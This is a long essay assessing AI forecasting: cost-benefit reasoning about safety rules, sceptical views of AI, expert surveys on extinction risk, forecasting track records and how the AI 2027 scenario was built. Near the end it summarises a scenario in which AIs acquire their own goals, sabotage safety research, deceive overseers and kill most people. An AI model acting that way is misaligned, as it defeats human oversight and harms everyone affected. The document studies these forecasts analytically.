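Agnostics still have to make choices, and those choices imply a view of the odds. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance, p, of an AI disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, the threshold Carlsmith uses. The rule saves an average of p/2 × $1 trillion a year, so it pays for itself when p is above 0.2%. Someone who opposes it must think that the chance is lower, that the rule wouldn't work, or that it would do some other harm, such as giving the government too much power.

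The same participant thought that uncertainty was enough to make stopping AI progress rational. That depends on what stopping would cost. If a ban cost $600 billion a year and halved the chance of the same disaster, it would save only $500 billion on average, even if the disaster were otherwise certain. To justify a ban, one would need to point to far larger losses, such as extinction, and estimate how likely they are. Agnostics therefore tend to have reason to support only cheap precautions, and not even those if they are equally unsure whether regulation helps or backfires.

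Some people object that nobody can forecast social change on this scale. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree. They call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but they think it is worth attempting for the same reason that armed forces rehearse a war over Taiwan. If social change is this unpredictable, people should be less sure of every outcome, including a slow and orderly transition. For policy, the objection favours measures that would help in many different futures, such as incident reporting and backups for critical systems, over plans that depend on one date.

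### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given the fullest account of what a critic expects instead. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, with people and institutions staying in control throughout. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the title doesn't mean that AI will matter little.

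Narayanan and Kapoor describe a series of stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as a better way to train a language model. Companies then build applications, which takes longer because a product has to work more reliably than a demonstration. Adoption is slowest, since people have to learn new habits, organisations have to rearrange their work, and in fields like medicine a product must also satisfy regulators. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came about four decades after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity. They also cite a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

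Suppose a new method takes one year to develop, its applications take another three and their adoption takes fifteen more, for a total of 19 years. If AI made the first stage ten times faster, the total would fall only to 18.1 years.

Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that AI will speed up the later stages too. A factory had to change its layout to suit electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could read a company's manuals and use its existing software, much as a new employee does. A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their products. In *AI 2027* the feedback loop runs inside one company, which both invents the AI and uses it for research, so how fast hospitals adopt AI hardly affects the loop. To show that this loop will also be slow, Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument about what limits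 AI research, such as scarce chips or slow experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions that others can check. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting tournaments can test the first prediction within a few years. If AI won clearly and repeatedly, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about how much room there is to improve on human performance, but they could still be right that adoption will be slow. Evidence against slow adoption could include hospitals or courts handing over important decisions within a year or two of AI becoming able to make them, or productivity growth jumping in many industries at once.

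The framework now has an explicit exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) called it correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. It is fair to limit a theory this way, but the exception covers the very event that *AI 2027* predicts, and it needs a threshold. According to METR's assessment, which Williams cites, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI itself. Narayanan could reasonably deny that a doubling is a discontinuity, but unless he says beforehand how much acceleration would count as one, he could also deny that a fivefold increase is.

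Narayanan also argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim has no such exception, so it would be wrong if a company fully automated its AI research in 2028 and most office jobs disappeared within the year.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with several of the *AI 2027* authors in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both groups think that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds what they call strong AGI, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They agree that it may not arrive this decade, and that AIs may go on failing at mundane tasks even after reaching top scores on most existing benchmarks. They also agree that AIs should not control critical systems, because alignment is unsolved, and that governments should learn to track what the companies are doing and watch for a secret intelligence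 explosion. Transparency rules can therefore appeal to people whose forecasts are decades apart. The two groups still disagree mainly about whether automating AI research will produce strong AGI within a few years.

### Erdil's probabilities

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the essay in which Barnett and colleagues called theories of doom unfalsifiable, has put numbers on that disagreement. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel's summary puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

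Erdil traces the gap to one mechanism, the software-only singularity, in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research produces better AI, even with a fixed supply of chips and real data. This feedback loop would continue for many orders of magnitude before dying out, and would yield something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be highly confident in this. In METR's equations, the dispute is largely about β, the rate of diminishing returns to software work.

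In the conversation itself, he gave the explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. If an explosion would lead to full automation soon afterwards, then which end of the range he means makes a real difference:

| Chance of an explosion | Chance per year until then | Chance per year from then to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within three years | about 3 points | about 4 points |
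| 20% before 2029 | about 10 points | 2.5 points |

If the figure is 10%, the danger is spread almost evenly over the years to 2040, but if it is 20%, the next two years are about four times as dangerous as the years after. Erdil would need a reason to believe that. One possible reason is that spending on chips can't keep growing at its present rate.

Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games store, and to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A single game that AIs couldn't beat would refute the first prediction. These predictions distinguish Erdil from people who think AI is about to stall, but not from Kokotajlo, who presumably expects at least as much.

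Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 is a better test between his view and Erdil's, because he thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research that year. Suppose a listener starts out trusting both men equally, reads Kokotajlo's figure as 55%, and guesses that Erdil would say 8%. The listener's trust in Kokotajlo's view should rise from 50% to about 87% if companies automate AI research in 2027, and fall only to about 33% if they don't. Kokotajlo has already said that it might take until 2028 or 2029, so the lack of full automation in 2027 would be evidence against his view but wouldn't refute it.

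Patel had expected a debate, but Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than he thought they would. Both consider even a 20% chance high enough that society needs a serious plan. If superintelligence is going to require a global treaty, both want the United States to stop antagonising China. They disagree about a pause, which Erdil thinks would be too early now. Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in charge in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, though he doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead by then.

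### The Alexander and Pinker exchange

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that such debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that people should bet on verifiable predictions, not on which speaker wins over the audience.

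Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October by citing some of Pinker's past statements. By his account, Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of OpenAI's GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the two took part in a written debate about whether larger language models would overcome the failures of smaller ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that later models would manage this, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, remembered Pinker as one of those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker remarked that AIs then couldn't work out that someone who was alive in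 the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially.

The trophies are the best evidence because the two men disagreed in advance about a specific failure, and later events showed who was right. The 2023 remark combines a description of existing systems, which may well have been accurate, with a forecast that has held up poorly. However, none of these statements is about catastrophe. Pinker could be wrong in every forecast about what AI can do and still be right that people will keep it under control.

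Pinker does have a theory with some testable content. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. On this view, an AI's skills needn't improve together. Alexander replies that they do, since the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. This is some evidence of a single underlying ability, but newer models also get more training of almost every kind, so their skills could improve together without one. If Pinker's argument depends on AI staying bad at some dangerous skill, he could strengthen it by naming the skill.

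Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, including just below human level. That is a good reply to anyone who is sure that AI will stop there. It gives much less support to his own claim that AI will exceed human intelligence at some point, because an unknown limit could still be below human level.

Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He noted that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. He also pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away, but acknowledged that the authors' medians were later. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker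 Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's description of such probabilities as "moods with decimal points".

Pinker has a point about the missing dates. Nobody can check Alexander's 30% chance of extinction at some unstated time, since survival never contradicts it and nobody could collect on the bet if extinction happened. Alexander's claim that each GPT generation will be better than the last can be checked, but it is about capability, and many people who doubt the risk would accept it. Bets of the kind Pinker prefers would be more informative, and one follows from his own theory. If the need for experiments is what limits AI, there should be scientific problems on which faster thinking barely helps. Pinker could name one and predict that AI won't have solved it by 2029.

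According to Robbins, the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. If so, their odds matter for policy only when a proposed rule is so burdensome that only one of them would accept it.

### Zitron's record and responsible scepticism

Alexander chose which of Pinker's statements to quote, and an opponent will naturally choose bad ones. The blogger and software engineer Dan Luu was more systematic in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* He picked Zitron, a writer and podcaster, as the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. He disclosed his own views and investments, worked through one prediction in detail, and then graded a longer list. He also judged the reasoning behind the predictions, because it can be good or bad whether or not a prediction comes true.

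The detailed case is a talk from November 2024. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with their accounts:

| Company | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Operating profit, 2023 | Operating profit, 2025 |
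|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135bn | $201bn | 30% | $47bn | $83bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307bn | $403bn | 23% | $84bn | $129bn |
| Microsoft | $228bn | $305bn | 18% | $101bn | $143bn |

Zitron had apparently relied on an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's users, although Meta publishes its own figures, which show no sustained decline. He also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine. Luu answered that even if this were true, YouTube and the cloud business could keep Google growing. Luu has criticized enthusiasts as well as doubters. In 2022 he graded the predictions of futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong.

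"Dying" has no deadline, and Luu concedes that someone could say Meta just hasn't died yet. A more careful sceptic could have predicted in 2024 that Meta's profits would start to lag behind its sales. That prediction would look good now, because Meta's operating profit grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026 while its revenue grew by 30%. Zitron's failure is also weak evidence against Narayanan or Erdil, because he doubted that the business was sound, whereas they expect AI to be very important but doubt that it will transform everything within a few years.

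Williams calls views like theirs responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving quickly and doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Williams counts both Narayanan and Pinker as responsible sceptics, though the statements Alexander quotes suggest that Pinker might not have met this standard in 2022 and 2023.

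Williams is broadly sympathetic to these sceptics but thinks their arguments have two limits. He knows of no argument that settles the matter, so sceptics have to allow that the people they disagree with may be right. The best sceptical arguments also concern only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They may show that AI will improve itself more slowly than proponents expect, or that superintelligence will be more uneven.

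If the disagreement is about speed and scale, sceptics should be able to give numbers, because "slower" means little without them. Williams mentions a forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. A sceptic who thinks this will take thirty years is still predicting change at more than three times the usual pace.

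## Expert opinion as evidence, and what it leaves out

Most people can't tell whether Carlsmith's 40% should have been 80%, or how soon research on AI software will run into diminishing returns. They can instead ask people who work on AI what they expect. Relying on experts is uncontroversial when the question is whether a bridge is safe, but with AI, how much weight their answers deserve depends on exactly what they were asked and how accurate they have been when someone could check.

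### Signed statements

The best-known statement is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories say preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning.

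People who agree on little else can sign such a short statement. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign, and neither has to explain how extinction would happen. Nobody counted the researchers who read the statement and declined to sign, so the share who agree with it is unknown. The statement is therefore good evidence against the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction, but very weak evidence of how large the risk is or what most researchers think.

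Later warnings have been somewhat more specific. In September 2026, several leading researchers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The time frame makes this warning more specific, but "meaningful" could still mean 2% or 40%.

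Cynics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to get their competitors regulated out of business. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and Bengio turned to activism the same year, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Three people are a tiny sample, and surveys of AI researchers are better evidence for the same point. Katja Grace has led such surveys since 2016. In *FAQ*, a post on their methods, she reports that the median respondents in industry and in universities both put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

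### What researchers say in surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most widely cited of these surveys, which took place in autumn 2023. The researchers defined experts as people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. They wrote to about 20,000 of them, and 2,778 took part.

One group of respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. They were to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group instead estimated when labour would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to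 do it better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast reached 50% in 2116.

These dates make little sense together. Jobs are made up of tasks, so once machines outperform people at every task they should be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast for full automation was 69 years later. The second group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. Some may also have thought the question was about adoption, although it told them to ignore that. Sarma and colleagues seem to make the same mistake when their review describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment.

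The wording of the question also matters, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others were given a set of dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave a probability for each.

| What respondents supplied | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| Years, for given probabilities | 17 years away (2040) |
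| Probabilities, for given years | 34 years away (2057) |
| Both versions, weighted equally | 2047 |

Sarma and colleagues put such effects at 10 to 15 years, and here the gap is 17. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the 2047 in the headlines is a compromise between two groups' quite different answers.

It also depends on statistical choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The average is 40% and the median is 20%, and an analyst could reasonably report either.

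The extinction questions have similar problems. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, although one cause can't be more likely than all the ways AI could cause that outcome combined. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but two random groups of this size shouldn't differ in this direction if they were reporting settled beliefs.

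An earlier study of college graduates found an even larger effect, with estimates nearly a million times lower when participants were shown examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, before answering. Grace doubts that AI researchers would change their answers that much, since those who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those who haven't.

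Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026. According to Alexander, 1,580 researchers took part. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Both results are close to those from 2023, when 41% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question, and 70% wanted a higher priority for safety. The figures were also well over a year old when they were published, which is a long time in this field.

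Opinion may have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. But the questions and samples differed, so it's hard to say how much of the change is real.

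### Should outsiders defer to the experts?

The case for deference is roughly that experts can judge the technical arguments about AI and outsiders can't. Agreement among many experts is evidence for a claim, so outsiders should mostly adopt the experts' view.

Outsiders are at a disadvantage on some questions, such as whether training could give a model goals that it hides from its developers, but much of the argument about AI risk isn't computer science. Carlsmith's second step is about companies' incentives, and the fifth is partly about whether governments would manage to contain a disaster. A competition lawyer or a historian of arms control might know more about these than someone who designs neural networks. Outsiders can also find some mistakes without technical training, such as the one in the dates 2047 and 2116. They still have to decide which experts to defer to, since Hinton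 and LeCun have similar credentials and opposite views.

The second premise, that experts can judge these things, mistakes skill at building AI for skill at forecasting it. A researcher often learns within days whether an experiment worked, but nobody gets feedback that quickly on a thirty-year forecast. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. Expertise has disappointed in other fields too. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going as well as how it would end, which made it unclear what their expertise consisted of.

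Tetlock went on to look for people who could forecast well. The term "superforecaster" originally meant someone in the most accurate 2% of a tournament run for the US intelligence community. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the institute also recruits superforecasters certified by the company Good Judgment. Unlike the researchers, superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on short-term geopolitical questions, and many of them know less about AI.

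There is little agreement among experts. Since 2025, the institute has regularly questioned more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

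Averaging can still produce a good forecast from scattered guesses if the errors are independent, because some are too high and others too low. Experts who read the same papers and work on the same systems also make some of the same errors, and averaging doesn't remove those. If individual forecasts have a typical error of σ years and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n forecasts is

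$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose σ is 20 years and n is 1,714, the number who answered the 2047 question. If the experts' errors were uncorrelated, their average would typically be off by about six months. With a correlation of 0.25, it would be off by about ten years, and adding ten thousand more experts would barely reduce that error. The real correlation is unknown, but a large sample mainly gives a precise measurement of what researchers believe, not of when the machines will be built.

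The sample may not represent the researchers contacted, because respondents chose to take part. In 2023, researchers who gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction made up 58% of respondents, but only about 8% of everyone Grace and colleagues contacted. If all the researchers who didn't reply thought the risk was negligible, the survey would greatly overstate how common that concern is.

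Grace gives good reasons to think otherwise. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, participants were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the word "extinction". More convincingly, people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They probably did not take the survey to promote a cause they had barely considered. Other surveys have a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter by AI Digest, a website about AI. They were mostly junior, expected AGI fairly soon and thought a catastrophe was quite likely.

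The case for deference therefore supports the modest conclusion that ordinary AI researchers, not just activists, think the risk of extinction is well above negligible. A government deciding whether to fund safety research may not need to know much more. But a government considering a halt to AI development needs to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or 16%, which are the median and mean of the same answers.

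### How the forecasts have fared

Some of these forecasts have now come due. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* describes as a meeting of two groups with different claims to know the future: experts on particular risks, and superforecasters. There were 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives scores for the 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests, and both groups badly underestimated it:

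| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

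The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent, but faster progress in language models raised all four scores, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than four. They still suggest that knowing about AI helped.

That advantage disappeared across all 38 questions, on which experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so the AI results don't show that technology always arrives sooner than forecasters expect. For example, the median expert expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million.

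Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so it is little help in deciding whose fears to trust. Sarma and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

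The institute's newer panel has had the same difficulty forecasting the speed of AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports panelists' forecasts of the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The longest horizon any AI had reached was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

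In the same survey, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups gave only an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the experts' conditional 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, so their unconditional median is somewhere around 2057.

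*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, looking back over 18 months of forecasts. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Researchers and other AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were generally a bit too optimistic. Todd thinks readers would have done pretty well by expecting what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18.

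| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

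Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's. Todd explains the errors by saying that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. Todd therefore often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a natural way to express uncertainty, but it can produce a number that fits neither trend. It would have been more useful to give both figures and state which observation would favour one over the other.

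There are reasons to be careful with the ranking. A forecast for the end of 2026 can already look too low in October, but it usually can't look too high until the year is over, so scoring early exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress. Company leaders mostly make loose public statements instead of answering the same questions as everyone else, so the scorer has more room to interpret their views. They also benefit from optimism whether or not it is accurate, and one run of accurate forecasts doesn't remove that incentive. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

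The worst miss was in mathematics. In the 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. A median of 2054 leaves room for a higher chance of an early solution, but if the chance is the same every year, it implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd had given a similarly low forecast, a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who did predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a 60% chance by 2040, but on the easier condition that AI need only help substantially.

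### What a model adds

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year. By 2023 it had moved another 13. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime and presumably changed people's minds. Researchers may have decided that computing power mattered more than they had thought, or that fewer breakthroughs remained, or they may just have been impressed. The survey answers don't show which, so it's hard to argue that they reacted too much or too little. In a model like METR's, the date moves only when somebody changes an input, and a critic can ask whether the evidence justified the change.

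Surveys do collect some reasons. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of explanation from their panelists, and the Forecasting Research Institute devoted a round of questions to AI speeding up AI research. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much funding, research effort or data. But the surveys don't show how the forecasts depend on these reasons. If a panelist writes that a shortage of chips will delay AGI until 2050, a reader who expects plenty of chips can't work out what date the panelist would have given without the shortage.

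This matters more for policy, where people want to know what would happen if they acted differently. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 may be assuming that governments restrict chip exports, or that they don't. Pollsters can ask about each case separately, but there are too many combinations of assumptions to cover them all. With a model, anyone can instead change the chip supply and run it again. Better forecasters won't necessarily remove the problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

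A model also helps people find out what they disagree about. Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2035 and another in 2070. If both enter their estimates in the same model, they may find that they agree on computing power and on how quickly AI will take over coding, and differ only on whether AI can learn to choose good experiments. They could then look for evidence on that question.

Modellers also rely on expert judgement, just less openly. Carlsmith's probabilities were one person's opinions, the MTAIR team added the opinions of his reviewers, and the AI Futures Model depends on its developers' judgement for several inputs. Splitting one guess into six might only add more chances for error. If six numbers are each off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of about 11. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor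 of 2.7. That is still large, and a single overall guess could easily be more accurate. An experienced researcher may have noticed something that the equations leave out, such as research taste in METR's case.

In a related defence of surveys, Grace argues that governments have to guess about the future whether or not anyone has a good model, because even leaving a technology alone is a bet on how it will turn out. Grace would prefer trustworthy quantitative models, but thinks that until they exist, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

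The objection is strongest when every input is a guess about something unprecedented, as most of Carlsmith's are, and weaker when modellers can replace some of the guesses with measurements. Growth in computing power and the length of tasks that AI can complete were matters of opinion a decade ago, but Epoch AI and METR now publish data on them. For the other inputs, modellers can ask chip engineers about supply, and researchers at AI companies about how much of their own work they have handed over to AI. Questions like these, which people can answer from their own work, make better use of expertise than asking a computer vision specialist for the year in which machines will outperform people at everything.

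## How AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model were built

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* in April 2025, replaced the forecasting model behind it that December, and has updated the new model twice since. It has published its code, its mistakes and most of its changes of mind, so readers can tell its measurements from its guesses, which is rare for AI forecasts.

### The story and how the authors wrote it

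*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its agents are unreliable in mid-2025, but by early 2026 AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027, as AI comes close to taking over coding, China steals the company's best model. Over the rest of that year the AIs build better and better successors until they reach superintelligence, and they acquire goals of their own. Researchers notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, an employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and the AIs spread through government and industry, arrange a sham peace with China's equally misaligned AI, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches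 to a safer way of building AI, which works.

According to the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more readable. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, first describing events up to mid-2025 and then working out what would follow until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that version and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about a crisis) and collected comments from over 100 people.

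AI 2027 has two endings. The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for a particular outcome, then added the slowdown ending to show how things might go well. Lifland says they tried to write a version in which the slowdown lasted long enough to make success likely, but couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published version, the company gains only a few months, and its safety work succeeds partly through luck.

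The authors tried to choose the most likely outcome on the big questions, but doing so for every event would have made the story too calm. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, any given month will most likely pass without one, yet the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland now thinks they probably included too few surprises. On other points, every option was unlikely. For example, they gave the AIs in the story one specific set of goals, although Lifland recalls giving that set a 10% or 20% chance.

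Five research supplements accompany the story. The authors finished most of the work on computing power early and copied the numbers into the plot. They wrote the supplements on timelines and takeoff late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so these mostly explain dates the authors had already chosen. When the writing began, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He thought AIs were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely started to train them for those. By publication his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

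An error in the timelines model removes a reason to believe the story's date and leaves readers relying more on Kokotajlo's intuition, which is harder to check. It doesn't refute the story itself, because the story didn't come from the model.

### From time horizons to automated coding

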